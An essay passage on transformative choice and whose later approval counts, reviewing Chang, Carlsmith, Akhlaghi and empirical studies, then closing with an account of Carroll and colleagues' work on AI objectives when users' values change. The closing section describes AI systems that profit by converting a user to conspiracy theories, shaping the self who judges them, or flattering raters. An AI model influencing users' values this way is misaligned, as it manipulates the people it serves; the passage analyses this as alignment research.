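Chang, like the decision theorists who let people choose by their current preferences, doubts that a predictable change of preferences prevents people from choosing rationally in the ordinary way. She is more interested in the possibility that making a choice, and not only what happens afterwards, can change a person.

Her argument depends on a relation between options that she calls being on a par. Suppose that neither having a child nor remaining childless would make someone's life go better overall. It may seem to follow that the two are equally good. Chang tests this by adding a small improvement, such as a part-time nanny:

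1. Having a child with a nanny is better than having a child without one.
2. If having a child without a nanny and remaining childless were equally good, having a child with a nanny would be better than remaining childless.
3. For many people, the nanny would not make it better.
4. So for them the two original options are not equally good, although neither is better than the other.

Such options are on a par if they are still comparable. Chang thinks that the reasons the world supplies have then run out, and that people can create a new reason by committing themselves to an option or to some feature of it. A woman might commit herself wholeheartedly to forming a bond with a child of her own. This gives her a reason to become a parent, and she may now have more reason to have a child than not to. She has also become a different sort of person, since the reasons didn't favour either life before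 she committed herself.

Chang gives priority to the reasons that don't depend on anyone's will, so commitment can settle a matter only when those reasons leave it open. This answers the worry that people could justify anything by committing themselves to it. Her example is a gangster who gives himself a reason to shoot an enemy's kneecaps simply by deciding to do it. If the reasons that don't depend on Ana's will count decisively against the cult, she can't make it the right choice by devoting herself to its leader. But if they leave politics and the monastery on a par, she can make one of them right for her by committing to it.

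This view combines an independent standard with a role for choice, and it explains why each of Ana's selves might reasonably approve of her own life. But Ana has to know when her reasons don't settle the choice. Two lives may look on a par because they are, or because she hasn't noticed what is wrong with one of them. In the second case she should keep looking, and committing to one life might make her stop.

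It is also unclear what could guide the commitment. If no further reason favours the monastery, Ana's commitment to it may seem no different from selecting it arbitrarily, which Chang calls plumping. Chang can answer that commitment creates new reasons and plumping does not. Many married people think they could have been just as happy with someone else, but that their commitment gives them reasons to stay that they wouldn't otherwise have. This is plausible, but it does not resolve a dispute between selves. If Ana commits herself to politics now and her later self commits herself to the monastery, each will have created a reason for her own choice.

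### The authority of hypothetical selves

Carlsmith reaches a more sceptical conclusion about idealized selves. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot called Clippy, whose goal of making paperclips is written in one identifiable place in its program. Nobody would need to idealize Clippy to find out what it valued, and an engineer could make it far cleverer and then check that the goal hadn't changed.

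People have no such place to look, only feelings, habits and principles that often conflict. Carlsmith imagines Giovanni, who thinks it wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit, but acceptable to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. He also sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. Giovanni has to give up at least one of these opinions. According to idealizing subjectivism, he should give up whichever one he would abandon after ideal reflection. But, as with Ana's retreat and her debates, different ways of reflecting might lead him to abandon different ones.

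Carlsmith's criticism still allows that people can be mistaken about how to get what they already value, as Fred is about the diamond, and that they can choose to give a hypothetical self's views as much authority as they like. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves have no authority beyond this, and that "you must actively create yourself". The original Joe is therefore free not to defer to galaxy Joe, however certain galaxy Joe may be about his patterns of light.

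If Carlsmith is right, Ana can still learn from the self who would emerge from her debates, since it may know facts she doesn't, and she may have good reasons of her own for admiring how it thinks. But if her two selves still disagree when both know all the facts, then on his view there is no further truth about which is right.

People seem able to trust the wrong self. A woman who has left a cult may say she should never have given its leader such power over her, and mean more than that she now prefers to trust other people. Carlsmith can agree if the leader lied to her, or if she lost something she had valued all along. If neither is true, he can only say she has since chosen differently. Someone who believes in an independent standard can say she was wrong to trust the leader, but has to explain how she could have known.

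### Choosing for someone else

These views may not help someone who is acting for another person. Suppose Ana's brother could stop her from going on the retreat. If there is an independent standard, he should ask which life would be better for her and treat her opinions as evidence. If Paul, Chang or Carlsmith is right, he can give her information but can't make the choice for her. His curiosity about who she might become isn't hers, his commitment can't create her reasons, and he can't decide for her which hypothetical self to trust.

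Farbod Akhlaghi, in *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy*, defends a principle that fits this conclusion. In one of his examples, Adam is thinking of becoming a parent and his brother Charlie wonders whether to try to stop him. Akhlaghi argues that Charlie can't justify interfering on the grounds that parenthood would be bad for Adam, because he can't know this in advance. Even if Charlie has a baby of his own, the same kind of experience affects different people differently. Adam's interests may also change, and Akhlaghi thinks it would be arbitrary to favour either his present or his future interests.

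Akhlaghi proposes that people have a right to decide for themselves whether to make a transformative choice and discover who they will become. He bases this right to revelatory autonomy on the moral value of helping to shape oneself. The right belongs to the person who faces the choice now, so others don't have to guess what that person's future self would want. They have a corresponding duty not to interfere, which is stronger when the choice is more likely to change the person's core values. For example, stopping someone from going to university needs much more justification than stopping them from eating their first cheeseburger.

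The duty not to interfere doesn't extend to someone who wants to discover who they would become by going on a killing spree. But Akhlaghi defines interference to include rational persuasion as well as force and manipulation. Charlie could fail to respect Adam's right by arguing too early or too forcefully, or by speaking as if he knew what fatherhood would be like for Adam.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025) argue in "Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?" (*Res Publica*) that no such right exists. They contend that Akhlaghi's account faces the same problems of knowledge as the accounts he rejects. They also argue that the right can't hold for many transformative choices, yet would hold for many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. They accept his underlying point that interference, even by argument, is justified less often than people suppose.

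Akhlaghi's own examples support the complaint about knowledge. If the strength of the right depends on how likely a choice is to change Adam's core values, Charlie has to predict Adam's transformation after all. Akhlaghi also says people may stop a friend who wants to cut off the lower half of their body to find out what it would be like, because the amputation would harm the friend. He must therefore think outsiders can sometimes know that a transformative experience would be bad for someone.

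There is also reason to doubt that discovery is the source of the right. If Adam already had three children and wanted a fourth, parenthood might have little left to reveal to him, but Charlie would be no more entitled to stop him than before. Adam's claim seems to come from a more ordinary kind of autonomy, since it is his life and his family.

Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, accepts Akhlaghi's right and adds a matching right to refuse transformation. He imagines Samuel, a seventeen-year-old who has enough credits to skip his last year of school and start university. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by forcing him to go, even if going early would make him happier. In his view, people have shaped themselves through their past decisions and are entitled to affirm the result. They can lose this right if their way of living wrongs others, as a bully's does. But the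 right doesn't depend on how good their present values are, so a helper can't override it merely by showing that the new ones would be better.

Silver suggests that the two rights may be parts of a more general one, which seems the better way to understand them. On that view, Ana's brother should neither block her reflection nor push her into it. This settles who should decide but not which decision would be an improvement, so he may be correct that she is about to make a mistake even if he has no right to stop her.

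These rights also give little guidance to people who can't avoid shaping someone else's values. Whether parents raise a child in their own religion, another one or none, the child will probably grow up to find that choice natural. A small child has no autonomous past to affirm and can't yet decide who to become. Silver accepts that someone who has only just become autonomous can't claim his right either, because they haven't yet made themselves who they are. Parents therefore need some view about which values are worth passing on, even if it is only that the child should be able to question them later.

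## What later approval shows: evidence from people whose lives changed

Parents may take a grown child's contentment as a sign that they passed on the right values. How well it supports that conclusion depends partly on where it comes from. People may approve of a change because they have learned something about the new life that they couldn't see before. Their feelings and standards may instead have adapted to what they now have. Or they may be defending a life because they chose it or are stuck with it. Of these, learning gives a person's earlier self the most reason to take the approval seriously.

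M. J. Crockett (2026) notes in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* that transformative experiences are hard to create in a laboratory, although psychedelic drugs are a notable exception. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people whose lives were changing anyway.

### Forecasts of feelings and values

The errors in affective forecasting that Dresser describes also occur outside illness. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who did most to establish the field, found that people overestimate how much both good and bad events will affect their happiness. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), they and their colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected the decision to make a large difference for several years, but former assistant professors who had already had the decision reported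 a much smaller difference.

Wilson and Gilbert offer two explanations. People think about the event and forget everything else that will fill their days. They also fail to foresee how well they will explain away a disappointment, an ability Wilson and Gilbert call the psychological immune system. If people can make peace with almost any outcome this way, the dread of Ana's earlier self and the contentment of her later self are both poor guides.

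The tenure study compared different people's answers, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Linda Levine and colleagues raised a more general problem in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012). Researchers often asked people to predict how they would feel and later measured their general happiness, but many participants had taken the first question to be about their feelings towards the event. When Levine's team made the questions match, people predicted the intensity of their feelings much better. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears in studies with matching questions. The meta-analysis Villiger cites is a further reason not to dismiss the earlier self's forecasts, even about transformative outcomes.

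People also seem to underestimate how much their values will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much these would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger expected. In a smaller study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see a concert today by their favourite band from ten years ago.

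This comparison is between predictions and memories, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura (2022) found a larger gap between remembered and predicted change among Americans than among Japanese participants, and the Americans also viewed their past more negatively. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues could compare the memories with a survey that had followed the same people over time, and the two agreed fairly well, but their result about values depends more heavily on memory.

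If the illusion is real, people who lock in their present values probably underestimate how many later changes of mind they are overruling. Those changes may not be improvements, since people who grow more selfish with age would also underestimate how much they will change.

### Living with a serious disability

Outsiders tend to think that serious disability makes life much worse. When Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues surveyed 714 American doctors for a 2021 study, 82% thought that people with significant disabilities had a worse quality of life than other people.

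Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The Disability Paradox* (1999). Of those whose disabilities were moderate or serious, 54% rated their quality of life as good or excellent. They often attributed this to a sense of balance between body, mind and spirit and to their ties to other people. Those who rated their lives poorly tended to mention pain, fatigue and loss of control. The interviews show that outsiders' expectations are often wrong, but they had no comparison group and no record of what the same people thought before they were disabled, so they can't show how anyone's judgement changed.

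Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) used a more revealing scale to study people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. They asked members of a French patients' association to rate their well-being from −5 (as bad as the worst period of their lives) to +5 (as good as the best period before the illness). Of the 65 who gave a rating, 47 counted as happy and 18 as unhappy. Defining the ends of the scale by each person's own past brings it closer to Pettigrew's common scale, although people may misremember how good their best period was. Only about half of the 168 people invited replied, and the most miserable may have been the least likely to do so.

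Studies that follow people over time give a less positive picture. Richard Lucas (2007) used data from large German and British surveys in which the same people were interviewed every year, including before some of them became disabled. Life satisfaction among those who became disabled fell after the disability began and, on average, recovered little in later years. This is compatible with the interviews, because people can call their lives good and still find them less satisfying than before. But it means complete adaptation can't be the usual explanation for their good ratings.

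A colostomy brings the bowel out through the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Dylan Smith and colleagues, 2006) compared patients who had a colostomy with patients whose colostomy had been reversed. Current patients rated life with a colostomy more highly than former patients did, and the former patients' ratings were close to those of people who had never had one.

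Current and former patients had all lived both with and without a colostomy, so both groups could claim to be Mill's competent judges, yet they disagreed. If current patients had simply learned that a colostomy is less bad than outsiders think, former patients should still believe it. Their lower ratings suggest that current patients' approval came from adaptation and faded once there was nothing to adapt to. But former patients may instead have forgotten what daily life with a colostomy was like. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they questioned different people at one time and didn't follow the same patients over time.

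None of this shows that disabled people's testimony is a case of sour grapes, an inference Barnes criticized. A person who has found new friends and new work has learned something about living with a disability, even if their standards have also changed.

### Women who obtained or were denied an abortion

The disability studies lack a comparison group of similar people whose lives went the other way. The Turnaway Study, which researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, ran from 2008 to 2016, comes closer to having one. The researchers recruited women seeking abortions at 30 American clinics and interviewed them every six months for five years. *Perceived abortion stigma and psychological well-being over five years* reports that 452 of the women had an abortion in the last two weeks before their clinic's time limit, and that clinics turned away 231 who had passed it. Women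 just under and just over the limit all wanted an abortion and were otherwise fairly alike. Their answers are evidence about approval, not about whether abortion is right or wrong.

Rocca, Samari and colleagues (2020), in *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion*, analysed the answers of 667 women who had an abortion, some near the gestational limit and some in the first three months of pregnancy. At each interview the women said whether, given their situation, the decision had been right for them. The researchers grouped "don't know" with "no".

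In a separate analysis, the researchers followed 161 women who did not get the abortion they had sought and asked whether they still wished they could have had it. Snyder (2024), a member of an anti-abortion group, quotes the figures in *The Overlooked Findings of the Turnaway Study*. The figures combine "don't know" answers with "yes" answers.

| | One week | First interview after birth | Five years |
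|---|---|---|---|
| Had the abortion and called it the right decision | 97.5% | – | 99.0% |
| Denied it and no longer wished for it | 35% | 88% | 96% |

These percentages are estimates from statistical models. In the raw data, about 95% of the women in the top row approved at every interview.

After five years, nearly everyone in both groups accepted what had happened, much as Ana would be glad of either choice. The women in the top row had wanted the abortion beforehand and went on approving of it, so their earlier and later selves agreed. Their approval was already as high after a week, so the years that followed can't have produced it. By contrast, most of the women in the bottom row changed their minds, and most of that change had happened by the first interview after the birth.

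Snyder objects that the researchers treat the first group's approval as a judgement and the second group's as a way of coping. The complaint has some force, since both groups were answering questions about their own lives, but the questions were different. A mother who says she still wishes she had had an abortion comes close to saying she wishes her child didn't exist, whereas the women in the other group could judge their decision without rejecting anyone they knew.

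Harman's account of future gladness fits the second group well. In long interviews with 15 of these women, researchers heard that bonding with the child and other good events had changed how they saw the refusal. Those who placed the baby for adoption felt worse about the refusal, which also suggests that attachment mattered, though they may have differed in other ways. Some of the women probably learned that they could manage better than they had feared. Self-justification in its usual form is a weaker explanation because the women had not chosen the outcome, though people can also talk themselves into accepting what they can't change.

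The women who were turned away also faced hardships that their acceptance of the outcome would not have revealed. Snyder reports that six months later they were more likely than the other women to be unemployed and to live below the poverty line, although many such differences had narrowed or disappeared by the end of the study.

Among women who had an abortion near the gestational limit, 41% felt some regret a week later and 90% felt relief, according to the Guttmacher Institute. Almost all the women who had abortions still said the decision was right, so even within one group, measuring approval by regret would give a very different result from asking about the decision itself.

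By the fifth year, 99.5% of the women who expected no disapproval from their community thought the decision was right, compared with 97.7% of those who expected a lot. Disapproving neighbours may have made some women doubt themselves, but women with doubts may also have been more likely to expect disapproval.

The main criticism of the Turnaway Study is that only 37.5% of eligible women agreed to join. Reardon (2025), in *Is relief the most common reaction to abortion*, argues that studies of clinic patients suffer from self-censorship. *The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women's Satisfaction* (2023) also calls for finer scales than yes or no. Reardon works for an institute that opposes abortion, but the point about scales is reasonable. The online surveys in these two papers have their own weaknesses, because they asked women in their forties to look back on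 abortions that might have happened decades earlier. Rocca and colleagues found that women who stayed in the Turnaway Study to the end began with much the same feelings as those who dropped out. This is reassuring about dropouts but doesn't show how the women who never joined would have answered.

Even an accurate average may mislead a person about her own chances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Moss argues that people can't apply a group's figures to themselves until they can rule out belonging to an exceptional part of the group. In the Turnaway data, 99.6% of the women who had found the decision easy or neutral thought it right a week after the abortion, compared with 94.6% of those who had found it very difficult. Someone facing a transformative experience may not know which of her traits predict whether she will later approve of her choice.

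### Levitt's coin toss

The economist Steven Levitt came closer to a true experiment in *Heads or Tails* (2021). He set up a website where people who couldn't decide whether to make a change, such as leaving a job or a partner, could toss a virtual coin. Heads meant making the change and tails meant not making it. Users tossed more than 20,000 coins, and Levitt surveyed them two and six months later.

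Many people ignored the coin, but those who got heads were more likely to make the change. For important decisions, they were also happier six months later and more satisfied with their decision. Because chance determined who got heads, the difference can't be due to bolder or luckier people choosing to change.

This is some evidence against the idea that people approve of whatever happens to them, since both groups would then have been equally satisfied. Some of the people who left a job presumably learned that it had been making them miserable. But self-justification could still explain the difference, because someone who has gone through the upheaval of leaving has more to justify than someone who stayed.

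The participants were also unusual in having sought out the website and being willing to consult a coin, and many never answered the later surveys. The result applies to people so undecided that a coin could sway them. Ana's earlier self, who clearly prefers to stay, is not that undecided, and neither is a contented person who has never wanted children. Six months is also too short to show whether anyone's values changed.

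### Approval after coercion

Detained psychiatric patients have less choice than Levitt's participants, who could disobey the coin. The psychiatrist Alan Stone described a "thank you" theory, under which doctors may override a patient's refusal of treatment if the patient would be grateful after recovering. Several research teams have since asked such patients whether they are grateful.

In the largest study, *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months* (2010), Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients in eleven European countries within a week of admission, and later asked them to rate the admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). After one month 55% gave a rating above 5, and after three months 63% did. The three-month figure ranged from 46% to 86% between countries, and differences in patients' diagnoses, symptoms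 and circumstances did not explain the range.

In a linked study of 22 English hospitals, published in 2009, Priebe's team identified 1,570 eligible patients, interviewed 778 of them at the start and reached 396 a year later. Only 40% of those reached thought their admission had been justified. Most of the eligible patients were missing from the follow-up, and the researchers suspected that the true figure was lower.

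Some patients who approve later never objected. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* (2022), a Norwegian study, reports that nearly a third of involuntary patients said soon after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. Approval can also fall. In a smaller study, 72% of patients initially thought their admission was necessary, but only 60% did a year after discharge. A later approval rate alone therefore doesn't show how many patients changed their minds, or in which direction.

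The best evidence of learning comes from a study at a London psychiatric hospital, where researchers tested whether patients could make their own decisions about treatment when they were admitted. About a month later, the researchers saw 94 of the patients who had lacked this capacity, and 35 had regained it. Of those 35, 29 (83%) said that the doctors had made the right decisions for them. Of the patients who had not regained capacity and could answer the question, 41% said so.

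The test of capacity may partly explain this result, which looks like people seeing clearly what their illness had hidden from them. The test considers, among other things, whether patients appreciate that they are ill and that treatment might help. Patients who accept this are more likely both to pass and to agree with their doctors, a circularity like the one that threatens Mill's test. Some patients were also about to leave hospital and may have said what they thought the staff wanted to hear, although the researchers stressed that they were independent.

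Later approval seems to depend on how staff treated people as well as on whether the treatment was needed. In the English study, patients who were more satisfied with their care in the first week were more likely to call the admission justified a year later. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that, among 1,353 patients in ten countries, 58% of those who had received forced medication approved after three months, compared with 65% of the rest. A review, *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, links later gratitude to good relationships between young patients, their carers and the staff.

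Patients who disapprove of their admission may still recognize that they were ill. In interviews by Katsakou and colleagues (2012), patients who thought their admission was wrong believed that less coercive help would have been enough, and saw the admission as a lasting threat to their independence. Others agreed that they had needed treatment but thought a shorter, voluntary stay might have worked. These patients may have learned as much from the experience as the grateful ones.

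Some patients want to authorize involuntary treatment before they need it. A self-binding directive is a document in which people consent to future involuntary treatment and which they can't revoke during the crisis it describes (*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*). *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed written answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder in the UK, about a third of whom had been detained at least once.

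Of the 565, 82% favoured such directives, 12% rejected them and 7% were unsure. Among those in favour, 89% wrote that illness distorts their thinking. Many described being well and being ill as distinct states. Among those who rejected them, 40% thought their judgement could still be valid when they were ill. One wrote that they enjoyed mania and moved their life on in important ways during it, which a psychiatrist might never accept.

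The sample is far from representative. The survey went to 20,134 people on a charity's mailing list, and fewer than 6% completed it or a parallel version for carers. Respondents also read at the start of the question that some people think such a statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged them to agree.

The answers still have an advantage over the approval of Paul's vampires. Bipolar episodes come and go, so many of these people have moved between the two states several times and seen what happens after each. Someone who remembers wanting to die while depressed, and later being thankful to be alive, has experienced both. Learning is therefore the most natural explanation for much of the support. But nearly everything the researchers know about the ill self comes from the well self's memory of it. People who know both states can also disagree about which one should decide, as the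 person who values mania shows.

### Telling the explanations apart

A better study would need records from before the change, a comparison group and some people who changed back. Suppose a monastery draws lots because its year-long retreat has more applicants than places. Before the draw, all applicants record what they care about, rate life with and without the retreat, and predict how they will rate both in five years. Researchers then ask winners and losers the same questions every year. If the losers become as pleased to have stayed home as the winners are to have gone, neither group's approval is much evidence about the retreat.

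To look for self-justification, the researchers could give some winners a place outright and ask the others to confirm that they still want to go. If the winners who had to confirm are more enthusiastic afterwards, some of their enthusiasm probably comes from having chosen. To look for adaptation, the researchers could study people who return to their old way of life, as with the colostomy patients. But people who abandon a contemplative life may have liked it less from the beginning. This is less of a problem with the colostomy patients, because a surgeon's decision to reverse a colostomy is less likely to depend on how much the patient minds it.

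If returning winners have learned something about the retreat, what they tell new applicants should help those applicants predict their own reactions. To separate a winner's judgement from attachment to their own story, the researchers could also ask the winner to judge an anonymous applicant whose recorded values match the winner's old ones. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025) did something similar in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, asking nine patients with schizophrenia how they would respond to someone in the condition that their own medical notes described. If the winner recommends the retreat only to people who already share the winner's new values, the approval depends on those values and offers little to anyone who doesn't hold them.

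Suppose the winners pass all these tests. They have learned what silence does to their anger, they can explain it to others, and their forecasts for new applicants are excellent. They now care more about calm than about politics. The researchers can establish that this preference rests on accurate beliefs about both lives, but they can't determine from the data whether calm deserves priority. They could also measure happiness, health or generosity and count a rise in any of them as an improvement. Ana's earlier self might reply that she would accept being less happy to go on fighting for justice, and more interviews would not show that she was wrong.

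## AI systems that serve people whose values change

Researchers can report that their data don't show whether calm matters more than politics, and they don't have to answer the question themselves. But an AI assistant that filters Ana's news and plans her days has to act on some view of what she wants, and its choices may change what she wants later.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. The assistant is in much the same position as the wife of Parfit's Russian, except that it may have caused the change. If its developers trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her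 worries about her health works better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

### Reward functions that change

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which lists the states the system may encounter and the actions it can take. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. A reward function gives each step a number that measures how good it is. The system follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

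This description normally includes a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state (written θ) the person might be in. The transition function now gives the probability of the next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world, and both can depend on what the AI does. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Each reward function can be applied to every step, including steps that occur when the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober man can judge what his friends should do when he is drunk, and he may judge it differently once he is drunk.

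Cognitive states include beliefs, moods and biases as well as values, so some changes of reward function are no more puzzling than Fred's learning that the diamond is in box B. Carroll and colleagues keep the category broad because developers' methods for inferring what people want can't reliably separate people's values from everything else that affects their answers.

A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. If one policy is best according to all of them, the AI can follow it however much the person changes. Ana's choice is ambiguous because her earlier self thinks it best to stay and her later self thinks it best to change. Better forecasts would not remove the ambiguity, since Carroll and colleagues already assume that the AI knows all the reward functions and how its actions affect them. Writing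 one large reward function that takes Ana's cognitive state as an input would not help either, because someone would still have to decide which self's rating it should use at each step.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he has his original outlook. The original Bob scores a step −100 if the AI shows him conspiracy theories and 10 if it does nothing. The converted Bob scores a step 100 if the AI shows him conspiracy theories and −100 if it does nothing.

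A developer has to decide whose ratings the AI should add up. Let R(θ, t) be the reward that cognitive state θ assigns to step t. Over three steps, numbered 0 to 2, three obvious objectives are:

- Real-time reward: R(θ₀, 0) + R(θ₁, 1) + R(θ₂, 2)
- Initial reward: R(θ₀, 0) + R(θ₀, 1) + R(θ₀, 2)
- Final reward: R(θ₃, 0) + R(θ₃, 1) + R(θ₃, 2)

Under real-time reward, Bob rates each step with the outlook he has at that step. Under initial reward, he rates every step with the outlook he has at the start, and under final reward, with the one he has at the end. If he starts with his original outlook, the totals are as follows.

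| The AI's policy | Real-time | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always show conspiracy theories | 100 | −300 | 300 |

Real-time reward can lead the AI to displease Bob once if that makes him easier to please afterwards, even though it sounds humane to reward the AI for pleasing him at every moment. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist gives a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one, for a total of 100H − 200 over H steps, while doing nothing gives 10H. Doing nothing is therefore better over two steps, with a total of 20 rather than 0, but the AI gets more reward by converting him if the horizon is three steps or longer.

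Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average available without it, an AI that maximizes real-time reward will cause the change, provided its horizon is long enough. Becoming a vampire, in Paul's example, is a change of this kind. If vampires rate their existence above the best that humans can achieve, on a common scale, such an AI would have everyone turned into vampires.

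Under final reward, converting the person scores 100 and not converting them scores 10, even over a single step. The AI scores higher by changing the person who will judge it into someone who approves. This is the simplest form of the objection to relying on a later self's approval, since the change itself produces the approval that is meant to validate it.

Initial reward protects Bob here only because he starts with an outlook most readers share. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the AI, the same objective requires it to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him back if he starts to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically asking Bob what he wants may not solve this, because once converted he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

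Someone could defend real-time reward by arguing that if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off converted. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes his two selves use the same scale. Pettigrew faced the same difficulty in combining the ratings of different selves. The selves could also exaggerate. If the original Bob knew the horizon was long, he could strengthen his objection from −100 to −10,000. The converted Bob could raise his ratings in response, and the escalation could continue indefinitely.

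A companion example uses the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once exercise has energized her, she rates being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she will be tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want Bob's system to convert him. Yet the two cases are mathematically identical, so no formula that uses only these ratings and transitions can favor nudging Diana without also favoring converting Bob.

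The difference must lie in facts missing from the numbers, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false or whether Diana chose to have a trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete without such facts, but they doubt that developers could anticipate and record all of them for a system that talks to people about every part of their lives.

### The writer's curse

An AI that serves only a person's initial values can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would hate it.

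An assistant that maximizes initial reward will urge Derek to write, because the initial, ambitious Derek rates a poet's life highly. Once he is a poet, his values change and he rates every further step −10. The assistant must still encourage him, because only his initial ratings count. It changes Derek's values as a side effect of satisfying his initial ones. There is no limit to how low the later ratings can be set in such cases, so serving the initial self can make the later self arbitrarily miserable.

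It is debatable whether this would wrong Derek, because he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. People sometimes thank a friend who kept them working on a thesis they had come to hate. But an assistant with this objective would never give up, whereas the friend presumably would at some point.

Under final reward, the best policy is to keep Derek writing until the last step and then let him stop. His old ambition returns in time for the final evaluation, so he is glad of all the poetry he hated at the time. Real-time reward, which converts Bob, serves Derek well by leaving him alone, but the objective that protects the original Bob makes Derek miserable.

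### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Several use the idea of natural change, meaning how the person's reward function would have developed if the AI had done nothing.

| Objective | What the AI does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Maximizes each step's rating by the self who lives through it | Pays the AI to create selves who are easy to please, like the converted Bob |
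| Final reward | Maximizes the last self's rating of every step | Ignores all earlier objections, so the AI gains by shaping its judge |
| Initial reward | Maximizes the first self's rating of every step | Locks in early values, and can still change the person and make them miserable, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | Maximizes ratings by the selves the person would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on their natural course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
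| Constrained real-time reward | Maximizes real-time reward, using only policies that leave natural change as it is | Rules out good influence along with bad, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Maximizes the present self's rating of the next step alone | Makes the AI less capable, and still allows quick forms of influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Maximizes one chosen reward function's rating of every step | Requires someone to choose the right function, and can move the person away from it |
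| ParetoUD | Leaves no reachable self worse off than inaction would, and wastes no improvement all can accept | Often permits only inaction |

Some of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Training a recommender system to maximize clicks over time is close to optimizing real-time reward, because people click on what they want at that moment. Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people to compare finished answers, which Carroll and colleagues liken to final reward. People may then prefer an answer because it flattered them or hid information from them, since they judge it after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues add that these matches are only approximate.

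An AI with myopic reward considers only the next step, so it can't plan a long campaign to change anyone, but it can still influence people in ways that are rewarded immediately. Clickbait earns a high reward when users click and leaves them disillusioned with later recommendations. A system with a longer horizon would account for that loss and might choose ordinary news instead, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also makes converting Bob more attractive, and no single length is safe for every kind of influence.

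Carroll and colleagues class Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, as a privileged reward function. If Ana's extrapolated values are the right ones for an AI to serve, maximizing them is by definition the right objective. But the mathematics doesn't determine which of her possible values are the right ones, and a developer who privileged the cult's values could use the same formula.

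Even if the AI serves the right values, Ana may never come to hold them. Probably no policy could produce the self who would emerge from perfect reflection, so the AI might serve that self's values while Ana went on disagreeing with them. As with Derek, the actions that score best by the privileged values might also push her further from them.

### Leaving no self worse off

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to avoid choosing among selves. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. Write EU(θ, π) for the total reward that cognitive state θ expects from policy π. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

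EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, inaction) for every reachable θ

where a cognitive state is reachable if at least one policy could bring it about. The "Pareto" part then excludes any permitted policy that the AI could replace with another that is better for some self and worse for none. A tutor could teach a pupil to love reading under this rule, provided that every self the pupil might become thought it at least as good as having no tutor.

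Bob's case shows why so few policies pass. His original self scores inaction at 10 per step, or 30 over three steps. Showing him conspiracy theories even once replaces a 10 with a −100, so the total falls to −80. The original Bob therefore blocks every policy except doing nothing. By the same arithmetic, Diana's tired self blocks the trainer from nudging her. Whenever two reachable selves disagree sharply about whether an action is better than inaction, one of them will veto it.

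In Carroll and colleagues' five worked examples, ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward are the only objectives that never lead to behavior the researchers judge clearly undesirable, whichever self the AI starts with or privileges. That is an advantage, but in most of those examples the AI avoids such behavior by leaving people alone, and people use a tutor or a therapy chatbot because they hope it will change them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

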